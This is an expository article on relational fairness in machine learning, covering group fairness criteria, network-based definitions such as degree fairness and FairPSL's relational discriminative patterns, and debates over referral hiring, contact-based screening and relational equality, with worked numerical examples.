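# Relational fairness in classification: judging decisions by network ties rather than individual attributes

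## Group fairness, networks and what "relational" means

In machine learning, relational fairness is an umbrella term for fairness criteria whose result depends on ties between people, such as who supervises whom, who sees whose outcome, and who has many or few contacts. Most fairness criteria compare a classifier's decisions between groups defined by a personal attribute, such as sex or race, and leave out these ties. Relational criteria grew out of these older criteria and use much of their vocabulary.

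### Classifiers and group criteria

Classification means using recorded information about a case to guess an outcome that nobody has yet observed. A bank, for example, might use an applicant's income and credit history to guess whether they will repay a loan. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes the recorded information as X, the true outcome as Y and the guess as Ŷ = f(X), where the function f is the classifier. A binary classifier has two possible outputs. In the loan example, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the bank predicts repayment and grants the loan.

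A protected attribute, written S, is a personal characteristic that should not disadvantage anyone in the decision. In employment, credit and housing, discrimination law specifies which characteristics are protected. Elsewhere the choice depends on the history of oppression and on the task (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*). Deleting S from the data does not prevent a classifier from using it, because many ordinary features correlate slightly with sex or race, and a classifier with enough of them can reconstruct the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this redundant encoding.

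Attribute-based group fairness therefore examines the decisions themselves. Its most common criteria, for any two groups a and b, are these:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b). Both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b). Among people who merit a favourable decision, both groups receive it at the same rate, known as the true positive rate.
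- Equalized odds: the same equality for Y = 1 and also for Y = 0. Both groups then have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, the false positive rate being the share of favourable decisions among people who do not merit one.

A confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates true outcomes against decisions, is enough to check all of them. Suppose that 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each group:

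| | Group a, granted | Group a, refused | Group b, granted | Group b, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Would default | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |

The true positive rate is 80% in both groups (48/60 in group a and 32/40 in group b), and the false positive rate is 20% in both (8/40 and 12/60). Equalized odds therefore holds, and so does equal opportunity. Demographic parity fails because the bank grants 56 loans in group a and 44 in group b.

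Now suppose the bank closes that gap by lending to 12 more members of group b, all of whom will default. Each group then has 56 loans, so demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity still holds, because the decisions about people who would repay have not changed. Equalized odds no longer holds, because the false positive rate in group b rises to 24/60, or 40%. The share of correct decisions over all 200 applicants drops from 80% to 74%.

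Those 12 loans illustrate an objection that Hardt and colleagues take from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. Demographic parity allows a decision maker to select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups have different rates of Y. A bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would grant 60 loans in group a and 40 in group b. Equalized odds always allows a perfect classifier, but it relies heavily on Y as a measure of merit. Where the recorded outcome reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against it are worth little.

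### What the group criteria assume

Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor (2018), in *Fairness in Relational Domains*, identify two assumptions behind this whole family. The first is that individuals are independent, so a list of attribute values describes each one. The second is that attribute values determine the protected group, which in the loan case is all female applicants and nobody else.

Independence covers two claims, one statistical and one causal. The statistical claim is that one person's record carries no information about another's. *Classification* describes the population as a static array, with one row for each individual and one column for each measured trait, and contrasts it with actual populations, which change as their members interact. The causal claim, which statisticians call no interference, is that a decision about one person has no effect on anyone else's outcome. Mitchell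 and colleagues give the example of a family in which refusing one member a loan makes it harder for another member to repay. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, add the example of drawing electoral districts, where judging how well a district represents a voter requires knowing who else is in it.

Calculating the group criteria requires neither claim, since anyone can count loans by sex even in a village where everybody is related. Independence provides a reason to look only at those counts. Hardt and colleagues describe their criteria as "oblivious", meaning that the result depends only on the joint distribution of S, Y and Ŷ. In the loan example, the eight counts in the table give that distribution, and they do not record ties. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds therefore come out the same whether the refused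 members of group b all know one another or each lives among successful borrowers. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Fairness in Graph Mining* with two drawings of the same population. Ties run freely across groups in one drawing and mostly stay within groups in the other, but criteria for independent data give the same result for both.

### Networks, homophily and graph neural networks

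A network, or graph, represents each person as a node and each tie between two people as an edge. A person's degree is their number of ties. An edge may be mutual, like acquaintance, or have a direction, like reporting to a manager. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry for persons u and v is 1 if the two have a tie and 0 otherwise.

The neighbourhood of radius r contains everyone reachable from a person in at most r steps along edges. Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian (2020), in *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective*, read it off the powers of the adjacency matrix. The entry for u and v in Aᵏ is positive exactly when some route of k steps leads from one to the other, so the neighbourhood of v collects every u for which this happens at some k up to r. (Taken literally, the formula puts people with at least one tie into their own neighbourhood from radius 2 on, since one can step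 out and back.)

For example, in a network of six colleagues, Ada, Bea and Cleo all know one another, Cleo also knows Dan, Dan knows Ed, and Ed knows Finn. Cleo has degree 3, Finn has degree 1 and the others have degree 2. Ada's neighbourhood of radius 1 consists of Bea and Cleo, and her neighbourhood of radius 2 also includes Dan.

The three women and three men in this office mostly know colleagues of their own sex. This tendency of people with similar attributes to form ties is called homophily. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the share of each node's neighbours that have the same protected attribute as the node, averaged over all nodes. The share is 1 for Ada, Bea, Ed and Finn, 2/3 for Cleo and 1/2 for Dan, so the average is 0.86. A colleague drawn at random from the other five would be of the same sex with probability 0.4, so the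 homophily here is strong. The comparison with random choice is needed because the average also depends on group sizes. In a large population with a 95% majority, it would be about 0.9 even if people formed ties without regard to the attribute.

Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, uses an index without this defect. Suppose two members of the same group are tied with probability p_in, and two members of different groups with probability p_out. For two groups, the index is (p_in − p_out) / (p_in + p_out). It is 0 when group membership doesn't affect who is tied to whom, and it approaches 1 as ties across groups disappear. With p_in at 3% and p_out at 1%, it is 0.5. Network researchers also speak of homophily in the outcome Y, which need not accompany homophily by group. For example, people may befriend others of their own sex without sorting themselves by creditworthiness.

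A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Each node starts with its features as a list of numbers. In each layer, the model averages a node's current list with the lists of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights learned in training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to get the node's new list. In symbols, a basic version is h′(v) = σ(W · mean of h(u) over v and its neighbours), where h is the old list, h′ the new one, W the weights and σ the nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model turns each list into a prediction. For example, if income is the only feature, W and σ are left out, and Finn earns 20 and Ed 60, Finn has 40 after the first layer. The first layer also mixes part of Dan's income into Ed's number, and the second layer passes some of that on to Finn. After k layers,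 a prediction can depend on everyone within radius k. In a homophilous network, predictions for the two groups therefore draw on different pools of people, and Dong and colleagues use a toy example to show how features that start out evenly spread can end up separating the groups. Degree also matters, because the model averages over three neighbours for Cleo but only one for Finn.

### Five roles for the network

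Using a GNN does not by itself make a fairness criterion relational. Dong and colleagues restate demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds for nodes, with the same formulas as for loan applicants. The edges affect the predictions, but the criteria don't use them. A criterion is relational when applying it requires knowing the ties, and the known examples use the ties for different purposes.

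Farnadi and colleagues use the network to define the protected group. One of their examples is an organisation in which younger women with older male supervisors have poorer chances of promotion. Membership of that group depends on the tie to the supervisor and on the sex and age of both people, so this definition needs protected attributes. Another of their groups, student authors who have no affiliation with a top-ranked institute, is defined without sex, race or age. Farnadi and colleagues reserve the term "relational fairness" for this use of the network to define groups, and treat attribute-based fairness as the special case in which the definition mentions no relation.

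The network can also determine whose outcomes people compare with their own. Masrour and colleagues imagine two applicants rejected by a prestigious university. All of one applicant's friends were admitted, and that applicant had more reason than the other to expect a place. This kind of test requires the outcomes of a person's neighbours and, in Masrour and colleagues' version, some measure of merit, but no protected attribute. Their group measure, fairness visibility, does require one, because it compares how often members of different groups perceive fairness.

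Networks can also be used to apply individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. The principle doesn't define similarity, but it can be measured from network ties. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, describe a version that uses the Jaccard index, the number of neighbours two nodes share divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. Ada and Bea have three distinct neighbours between them and share one, Cleo, so their similarity is 1/3. This method requires no protected attribute, but Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has properly validated such measures against human judgements of fairness. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, use pairwise similarity to measure inequality between parts of a network. They also work without group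 labels, and rely on homophily to connect the network with the groups that the labels would have identified.

Under degree fairness, a person's position in the network should not matter. It requires equal accuracy, or equal outcomes, for people with many ties, like Cleo, and people with few, like Finn. The adjacency matrix alone determines these groups, so again no protected attribute is needed.

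The last role of edges is as a route by which other people's protected attributes can enter a decision. A model that ignores an applicant's own race may still pick up the race of the applicant's friends. Graph counterfactual fairness, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, requires that a prediction stay the same when the graph is replaced with a counterfactual version. Of all the relational notions, this one requires the most information: the protected attributes of the person and their neighbours, and a causal account of what else would have been different.

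Surveys tend to divide the field by the form of the fairness criterion. Dong and colleagues distinguish group, individual, counterfactual, degree-related and application-specific fairness, while Zhang and colleagues use only individual and group fairness and include the work on degree under group fairness. Both schemes are convenient for choosing a method, but they place ordinary demographic parity for nodes next to criteria that make no sense without edges, and neither has a separate heading for protected groups defined by a relation.

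### Two terms that sound alike

Link prediction is the task of guessing which pairs of people have or will form a tie, for instance to suggest contacts on a professional network. Its usual fairness criterion, dyadic fairness, is demographic parity for pairs, meaning that the model should predict links within groups and links between groups at the same rate. Unlike relational fairness, which concerns decisions about people who have ties, dyadic fairness concerns the ties themselves, and it requires the protected attribute. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) show in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that a model can easily satisfy this criterion while favouring one group. Suppose a model links 60% of male pairs, 20% of female pairs and 40% of mixed pairs. If there are as many male pairs as female pairs, the rate within groups is 40%, the same as the rate between them, so the criterion is met. A stricter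 version in the survey by Dong and colleagues compares every combination of groups separately and would reveal the gap of 40 percentage points between male and female pairs.

Philosophers use "relational equality" in a different sense, to mean a social ideal in which people relate to one another as equals.

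## Why ties between people might matter to fairness

Fairness criteria that use ties between people need a justification because they require more data than demographic parity does, and some of that data is sensitive. Economists and computer scientists argue that opportunities travel along ties. Critics of online hiring argue that employers judge applicants by their connections. Political philosophers argue that justice concerns how people relate to one another, not only how much each person gets. The first two arguments give some support to criteria based on networks, but the philosophical argument gives much less support than its vocabulary suggests.

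### Referral hiring

Many employers fill jobs by asking current employees to recommend someone. Okafor (2020), in *Seeing Through Color Blindness*, cites estimates that referrals fill about half of all jobs in the United States. Okafor's argument that this can be unfair rests on four premises:

1. Employees refer people with whom they have a tie.
2. When two people meet, they are more likely to form a tie if they belong to the same group, and this bias is equally strong in both groups.
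3. One group is larger than the other, but their members are equally able and equally likely to have ties.
4. Belonging to the larger group is not a merit.

If all four conditions hold, members of the smaller group get less than their share of referrals even though they are no less deserving. This can happen even if the employer isn't prejudiced and doesn't know which group anyone belongs to.

Okafor gives a small example, which is easier to follow when scaled up to a firm with 90 employees. Sixty belong to the majority and 30 to the minority, and the job candidates they meet are also two-thirds majority. Two people who meet form a tie with probability 2/3 if they are from the same group and 1/3 if they are not. A majority employee meets two majority candidates for every minority candidate, so their ties divide in the ratio 2 × 2/3 to 1 × 1/3, or 4 to 1. For a minority employee the ratio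 of own-group ties to others is 1 × 2/3 to 2 × 1/3, which is even. Each employee then refers one acquaintance at random:

| | Majority candidates referred | Minority candidates referred |
|---|---|---|
| By 60 majority employees | 48 | 12 |
| By 30 minority employees | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 63 | 27 |

Minority candidates make up a third of the pool but get only 30% of the referrals. Suppose the employer hires one in three referred candidates from each group, 21 from the majority and 9 from the minority. Demographic parity holds among the referred candidates, even though the minority got three fewer referrals than its share of the pool would give it, because that gap arose before the employer made any decision.

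Okafor's full model adds wages. Firms cannot observe ability before hiring, but able workers tend to know other able workers, so a firm with a productive employee gains by asking for a referral. Referred workers earn more than those hired on the open market, so a group with fewer referrals has lower expected pay. If both groups are equally likely to have ties, a minority can always make up its shortfall in referrals if its members prefer each other strongly enough. Having more ties is not always enough to close the gap. If 80% of majority workers have a tie and the bias toward one's own group is 0.8 in both groups (where 0.5 means no bias and 1 means all ties are within the group), giving every minority worker a tie would not close the gap once the majority exceeds about 63% of the workforce.

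The result depends heavily on how equal bias is defined. Okafor holds the bias per encounter equal. If instead both groups refer their own members 80% of the time, the 30 minority employees make 24 referrals within their group and 6 outside it. Minority candidates then receive 36 of the 90 referrals, or 40%, which gives them the advantage. They gain because the minority makes only 6 referrals to the majority and receives 12, whereas in Okafor's version it makes 15 and receives 12. Okafor reasonably rejects the alternative because referring one's own group 99% of the time shows little bias in a group that makes up 99% of the population but a great deal in a group half that size. However, Okafor also states that the majority would still have the advantage under the alternative, and the formulas given for it imply the opposite.

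The available data do not fit the premise of equal bias either. Okafor uses a national survey of friendships among American school students to estimate a bias of 0.55 for white students and 0.82 for black students. A white worker would then refer another white worker 74% of the time, and a black worker would refer another black worker 66% of the time. At these rates, black workers would receive about 38% of referrals while making up 30% of the workforce. Okafor nevertheless reports a pay gap of up to 3.2% against black workers. The wage formulas behind this figure divide each group's job offers by the number of able workers in both groups, when they should divide by the number in that group alone. A larger group would therefore appear better off even if nobody preferred their own group, so the 3.2% is not good evidence of an effect.

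The argument is stronger when it rests on who already has a job rather than on group size. Suppose that 80 of the 90 employees belong to the majority, and that everyone refers their own group 80% of the time. Minority candidates receive 16 referrals from majority employees and 8 from minority employees. That total of 24 is below the 30 they would receive in proportion to their share of the pool. Past exclusion therefore continues to disadvantage minority candidates after the prejudice behind it has gone. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2026), in *The role of referrals in immobility, inequality, and inefficiency in labor markets*, find that referrals combined with homophily also lead to immobility. Miller and Schmutte, in *The Dynamics of Referral Hiring and Racial Inequality*, similarly found that firms in Brazil are more likely to hire candidates of the founder's race and less likely to dismiss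 them, and that these differences shrink as a firm makes more hires.

Defenders of referrals can answer that the advantage is earned. Employers tend to place more trust in applicants referred by their own employees (Pandya 2020), and they have reasons to. An employee knows things about a friend that a CV leaves out, and risks their own reputation by recommending someone unsuitable. Many people also work hard to build professional contacts. A referral is therefore good evidence about the person who has one, but the lack of one is not evidence against anyone else. In the 90-employee example, the candidates who miss out are just as able as those who took their places. The existing pattern of referrals is also not always the most productive one. Bolte and colleagues identify conditions under which spreading referrals more evenly reduces inequality and improves future productivity. The objection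 does count against any criterion that demands equal outcomes for people with different ties, because an adjacency matrix has the same entry for a contact earned through years of good work as for a cousin.

### Could better attribute data do the same job?

Detecting the referral gap doesn't require network data. If the firm's employees know 600 majority and 300 minority candidates, the firm's 21 majority hires are 3.5% of the majority candidates and its 9 minority hires are 3% of the minority candidates. Anyone who records group membership and counts all potential candidates, including those without a referral, can see this gap. Ties help explain it, for example by showing whether it comes from referrals or from interviews, but the fairness criterion can remain demographic parity.

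Attributes such as race and sex are less useful for judging fairness when disadvantage doesn't follow group lines. Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019), in *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, argue that poorly connected people face a form of inequality distinct from those based on class, race or gender. They describe a network of four people in which news can pass from the first to the second, and from the second to the third and fourth. Suppose the first person hears of a job, and anyone who hears passes the news on along each link with probability 10%. The second person hears of it with probability 10%, and the third and fourth with probability 1% each. An employer who can tell one more person does best to tell the second, which raises the chances of the last two to 10% each. Nobody is worse off, but the gap between the average chances of the first pair and the second pair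 grows from 54 to 90 percentage points. The example includes no attributes, so comparing people by attribute could not reveal this gap.

One could still record each person's distance from the source of the news and treat it as an attribute. *Fairness across Network Positions in Cyberbullying Detection Algorithms* (2019) does this with centrality, a measure of how central someone's position in a network is. People at the edge of a network tend to suffer more bullying, and there is less data about them for training an algorithm to detect it. A database can store distance or centrality alongside age and sex, but calculating either one requires data on the ties between people. A person's distance or centrality can also change when two other people become friends or fall out, unlike their age or sex. Such attributes make a relational criterion easier to apply but don't replace it.

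### Judging applicants by their contacts

Employers can also use ties as evidence about an applicant. In 2014 danah boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick published an essay on this subject, *The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination*. According to Fish and colleagues, it illustrates how sites like LinkedIn might pass on advantage and disadvantage more directly than older social networks did. The essay concludes that models of discrimination and mechanisms of accountability, which centre on the individual, need rethinking.

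The argument's factual premises are that employers can find out whom an applicant knows and that some let this influence their decisions. Its moral premise is that it is unfair to penalise applicants for their contacts, because people have limited control over who their contacts are and almost none over what those contacts do. To see why a separate criterion might be necessary, suppose that 20 men and 20 women apply for jobs, all equally qualified, and that half of each group know someone at the firm. The firm hires 8 of the 10 men with a contact and 2 of the 10 without, and does the same with the women. Demographic parity holds because half of the men and half of the women are hired, but applicants with a contact are four times as likely to be hired as those without.

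*Networked Employment Discrimination* (Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, 2014), a report for the research institute Data & Society, collected evidence on whether employers judge applicants by their contacts. Google asked applicants to list everyone they already knew at the company, and some personnel managers used LinkedIn to check whether a candidate knew other employees. In a 2009 Microsoft survey, 70% of personnel professionals said they had rejected candidates after searching for data about them, while only 7% of consumers thought their online reputation had affected their job prospects. The survey shows that recruiters look people up without their knowledge, but it covers everything they find, not just contacts. Rosenblat and colleagues write that too little is known about how employers use these methods, and that many of the questions they raise are speculative. Their evidence shows that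 screening by contacts was possible and that a few employers did something like it, but it doesn't show how common this was, and it is more than a decade old.

*The Structuring Work of Algorithms* (boyd, 2023), a later essay, puts more weight on the law. Antidiscrimination law starts from classes of people, such as those defined by race or sex, and in boyd's view does not account for networks, although some legal systems do protect people who are treated badly because of someone else's protected attribute. A machine learning system does not need such classes, because it can group people by their position in a network. It could therefore discriminate in a new way that is hard to match to a legal category.

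Rosenblat and colleagues accept that social networks can be strong predictors of a person's behaviour or situation, but employers already forgo some useful predictors for the sake of fairness. Evolv, a recruiting software company, found that people who live far from their workplace are more likely to quit, but left distance out of its hiring algorithms because using it might harm disadvantaged communities. The case for excluding contacts is at least as strong, since a prediction based on them judges applicants partly by what other people have done. This reasoning supports a fairly narrow criterion, that a decision should stay the same if only the applicant's contacts change. It does not support equalising how many contacts people have, or comparing an applicant's result with those of their friends.

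### The surveillance objection

An auditor checking whether contacts affected a decision needs a record of who knows whom, but an employer can use the same record to penalise applicants for the people they know. The record also covers people who never applied for anything. An applicant may agree to disclose a friendship, but the friend has not agreed, and neither can know how the information will be used later. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that personal data are increasingly used for purposes far removed from the one for which people provided them.

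Errors in such records can be hard to correct. Rosenblat and colleagues describe Dan Abate, a technology worker who does not have diabetes but appeared on a diabetes mailing list because a data broker had listed him as interested in the disease. Someone could be wrongly linked to another person in the same way. Legal remedies offer little help, because a plaintiff usually has to trace an injury to a particular defendant's conduct, and harm that spreads through a network often has no single source. Removing sensitive details after collection doesn't always work either. Social Intelligence, a company that compiled reports on job candidates, blacked out race and age in the text but left in the photographs. Ties could also reveal such details, since in a strongly homophilous network a list of someone's friends indicates their probable race even if they chose not to state it.

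Supporters of network criteria can point out that enforcing equality has always required sensitive data. As boyd observes, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 required the state to collect data about people by race, sex and other categories to support claims of discrimination. Companies such as LinkedIn already hold records of ties, so an auditor could do the calculation on their systems and publish only totals. This is a good answer where the decision maker already has the ties and uses them, but it doesn't justify a bank or an employer starting to collect them. An employer worried about screening by contacts can stop asking applicants whom they know, and one worried about referrals can advertise its jobs openly and count hires by group.

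### Relational equality

Philosophers called relational egalitarians want a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. Elizabeth Anderson's article *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is a standard statement of their view. The rival view, distributive equality, concerns how a society should divide goods such as income or opportunities. Wegner, Decker and Leicht-Scholten explain in *Beyond Distributions* that relational egalitarians also care about unequal shares, but regard them as a symptom of unequal social relations.

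*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) applies this view to classifiers. Kong starts from the premise that unfair systems are wrong because they sustain structural inequality, meaning lasting arrangements that privilege some social groups over others. Such systems can deprive people of goods such as money or jobs, and they can also spread stereotypes or make groups invisible. Criteria such as demographic parity and equalized odds deal only with how benefits and burdens are distributed. A system could satisfy them and still reinforce the idea that some people are inferior, so Kong concludes that machine learning needs relational equality as well as distributive equality.

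Naudts (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young. For Young, oppression prevents people from developing and using their abilities, and domination prevents them from taking part in decisions about the rules they live under. Naudts adds that a fairness metric may equalise access to credit only at one moment, and only among people who were able to apply. Counting more widely can partly answer this objection, as in the referral example, but counting loans doesn't show who has a say in the bank's rules.

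Even if justice concerns relations, it does not follow that fairness metrics should use graphs, because an edge in a graph is not a relation of respect or domination. Two offices could have the same staff and the same reporting lines, but employees in the first could challenge the manager's decisions and appeal against dismissal, while the manager of the second could humiliate people and dismiss them at will. The adjacency matrices would be identical, so any metric calculated from them and from the same set of decisions would give both offices the same result, although a relational egalitarian would condemn only the second. Most network metrics are also distributive in the philosophers' sense. Degree fairness, for example, concerns how accuracy or favourable outcomes are shared.

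A defender of network metrics could label the edges more carefully, with labels such as "can dismiss" or "sets the working hours of". That would bring a graph closer to what relational egalitarians care about, but it would not settle which positions are unjust. Kong cites Anderson's example of a single discriminatory act against someone with green eyes, which is unfair but is not structural inequality, because structural inequality has to be systematic, built into institutions and lasting. A person may have few ties because they moved to a new city last month, which does not by itself make them anyone's inferior. To find out whether people with few ties are also those society treats as inferior, a relational egalitarian would often have to look at race, sex or class again.

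Graphs can still provide evidence about domination in particular cases. One example, from boyd's essay, is scheduling software, which employers commonly use to assign shifts so that workers have few chances to get to know one another, making it harder for them to form a union. The software might satisfy attribute-based criteria if it treats men and women alike. A record of who works with whom could show that the same people rarely share a shift twice, and that this began when the software was introduced. Calling the result domination would still require facts that the record lacks, such as who chose the software's objective and whether the workers could contest it.

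## Protected groups defined by relations

When Farnadi and colleagues introduced the term "relational fairness," they kept the usual comparison between a protected group and other people but let network ties help define the groups. Their example is younger women with older male supervisors.

### Discriminative patterns

Farnadi and colleagues describe groups in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and the relations between them. Its smallest statements, called atoms, express an attribute, such as Female(v), or a relation, such as Supervise(u, v), which means that u supervises v. Longer formulas combine atoms using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "for every u" (∀u) and "there is a u such that" (∃u). A formula that leaves one variable v open defines the set of people for whom it is true.

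A discriminative pattern is a pair of such formulas, (F1, F2). F2 selects the people to compare, and F1 divides them:

- The protected group contains everyone for whom F1 and F2 are both true.
- The unprotected group contains everyone for whom F2 is true and F1 is false.

For the supervisor example, Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor (2018), in *Fairness-Aware Relational Learning and Inference*, give this pattern:

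- F1[v] = Female(v)
- F2[v] = Young(v) ∧ ∃u (¬Young(u) ∧ ¬Female(u) ∧ Supervise(u, v))

F2 selects young workers with an older male supervisor, and F1 separates the women among them from the men. The pattern therefore needs protected attributes of both the worker and the supervisor.

The measured gap depends heavily on which formula contains the tie. Suppose a firm has 200 employees. Among young workers with an older male supervisor, it promotes 4 of the 20 women and 10 of the 20 men, and it promotes 32 of the other 160 employees. Under the pattern above, the promotion rates are 20% for the women and 50% for the men, a gap of 30 percentage points. If F1 instead described young women with an older male supervisor and F2 covered all employees, the comparison group would be the other 180 people. The firm promotes 42 of them, or 23%, so the gap would shrink to about 3 points.

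The main example in the 2018 work needs no protected attribute. Two reviewers assess each paper submitted to a conference, an area chair summarises their reviews, and the programme chair has time to read only the summaries. The organisers know that a student's affiliation has nothing to do with the quality of their paper, yet students from undistinguished institutes are under-represented, perhaps because their writing style distracts reviewers. The pattern is:

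- F1[v] = ∀u (¬Affiliated(v, u) ∨ ¬TopRank(u))
- F2[v] = Student(v)

F1 is true of people who are not affiliated with a top-ranked institute. The protected group is therefore student authors without such an affiliation, and the comparison group is student authors with one.

Some evidence suggests that affiliation affects real reviews. In *Causal Relational Learning*, Salimi, Parikh and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,075 papers submitted to ten computer science conferences and workshops. They estimated that belonging to a prestigious university raised an author's scores when reviewers could see authors' names, and found no significant effect when names were hidden. The estimate depends on their assumptions about what else influences scores, but it agrees with earlier controlled experiments.

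### Three measures of the gap

Let p1 be the share of the protected group that is refused, and p2 the share of the unprotected group. Farnadi and colleagues use three existing measures:

- Risk difference: RD = p1 − p2
- Risk ratio: RR = p1 / p2
- Relative chance: RC = (1 − p1) / (1 − p2)

They associate the first with UK law, the second with the EU Court of Justice and the third with US courts. Given a tolerance δ from 0 to 1, a decision process is δ-fair if RD lies between −δ and δ or, for the other two measures, if the ratio lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

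Suppose that 40 student authors have no affiliation with a top-ranked institute and 60 have one, and that they submit to two conferences, the second much more selective:

| | Refused, no top institute | Refused, top institute | RD | RR | RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conference | 28 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Second conference | 38 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.50 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the first conference fails on every measure. The second passes on RD and RR, even though students at top institutes are twice as likely to get in. When a conference rejects nearly everyone, the refusal rates of any two groups will be close, and only RC shows the difference. Whether the allocation of promotions, prizes and other scarce goods passes the test can therefore depend on the measure chosen.

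All three measures are based on demographic parity, so they do not depend on the quality of the papers. Leaving quality out is defensible here because the organisers know that affiliation and quality are unrelated.

### Predicting with weighted rules

The programme chair has to work out from the summaries which papers are good. Farnadi and colleagues do this with probabilistic soft logic (PSL), a programming language for making predictions about connected things. A PSL program consists of if-then rules with weights, and its atoms can take any value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One of the eight rules in the paper-review program expresses the idea that good papers get positive reviews:

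HighQuality(p) ∧ Reviews(r, p) → PositiveReview(r, p)

PSL computes "a and b" as a + b − 1, or as 0 if that is negative, and "not a" as 1 − a. If a paper's quality has the value 0.9 and r certainly reviews it, the if-part has the value 0.9 + 1 − 1 = 0.9. If the value for a positive review is only 0.6, the rule is violated by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The rule is fully satisfied when the then-part's value is at least as high as the if-part's.

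PSL multiplies each shortfall, or its square, by the rule's weight and adds up the results over all papers and people. It then chooses the unknown values that minimize this total. This step is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference because PSL assigns higher probability to sets of values with smaller totals. Rules with infinite weight allow no shortfall. Two such rules in the paper-review program force the value for "this author presents at the conference" to equal the value for "this author's paper is good".

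The predictions also depend on one another. Another rule makes a reviewer who likes one paper less likely to praise the next:

PositiveReview(r, p1) ∧ Reviews(r, p2) → ¬PositiveReview(r, p2)

### Adding the fairness constraint

FairPSL, the fairness-aware version of PSL, looks for the smallest total among only those solutions that are δ-fair. Let n1 and n2 be the sizes of the protected and unprotected groups, and a and c the numbers refused in each. For the risk difference, the constraint is

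−δ · n1 · n2 ≤ n2 · a − n1 · c ≤ δ · n1 · n2

At the first conference, the middle term is 60 × 28 − 40 × 30 = 480. This exceeds the upper limit of 240 for δ = 0.1, so FairPSL has to return a different solution.

Because acceptance must equal estimated quality, FairPSL can close the gap only by revising its estimates of paper quality. Those revisions can affect other papers. If it raises a student's paper from 0.4 to 0.7, the value for a positive review of that paper also rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The same reviewer also has a professor's paper, with a value of 0.6 for a positive review. The second rule had no shortfall before the change, since the student's value of 0.4 equaled 1 − 0.6. Now it falls short by 0.3, and one way to remove the shortfall is to lower the value for the professor's review to 0.3, even though the professor belongs to neither group in the constraint.

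MAP inference in PSL is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it in a reasonable time even with many variables. Farnadi and colleagues prove that the problem stays convex if F1 and F2 contain no atom whose value PSL has to infer and every atom in them is either fully true or fully false. The group sizes are then fixed numbers known in advance, and a and c are simple sums of the unknown decisions. If group membership were unknown, n2 and a would both vary, and the constraint would contain their product. Partial membership can make the problem non-convex even when its value is known. Someone who belongs to the protected group to degree 0.6 and gets acceptance value d adds 0.6 − d to the refusals until d reaches 0.6 and nothing beyond that, and this kink can destroy convexity. A problem that violates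 these conditions may still be convex.

FairPSL applies its fairness constraint to values between 0 and 1, but a conference has to accept or reject each student, so its decisions can be unfair even when the values satisfy the constraint. Suppose all 40 protected students get 0.45, while half of the 60 students from top institutes get 0.9 and half get 0. Both groups average 0.45, so the risk difference is 0. If the conference accepts everyone above 0.5, it takes 30 students from top institutes and no protected students.

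### What the experiments found

Farnadi and colleagues tested FairPSL on three artificial datasets of 102, 109 and 101 papers. Each dataset had 20 institutes and 30 reviewers, with two reviewers chosen at random for each paper. The datasets differed in how likely a good student paper was to get a positive review. In the first, the probability was 30% for students outside top-ranked institutes and 70% for students at them. It was 60% for both groups in the second, and 50% and 90% in the third.

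FairPSL met the constraint even with a tolerance of 0.001. Farnadi and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen author who merits acceptance above a randomly chosen one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results with a risk-difference constraint of 0.001:

| Authors | Dataset 1, PSL | Dataset 1, FairPSL | Dataset 2, PSL | Dataset 2, FairPSL | Dataset 3, PSL | Dataset 3, FairPSL |
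|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected students | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| Unprotected students | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.944 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.737 |
| Non-students | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.829 | 0.701 | 0.769 |
| All authors | 0.834 | 0.887 | 0.810 | 0.776 | 0.762 | 0.793 |

Accuracy fell in every group on the second dataset, so Farnadi and colleagues' conclusion that FairPSL guarantees fairness "without hurting accuracy" holds only for the first and third. If the datasets follow the order of the settings above, the second is where reviewers treated good student papers alike. That could explain the loss, because the constraint had less bias to correct and may have evened out a chance difference in quality.

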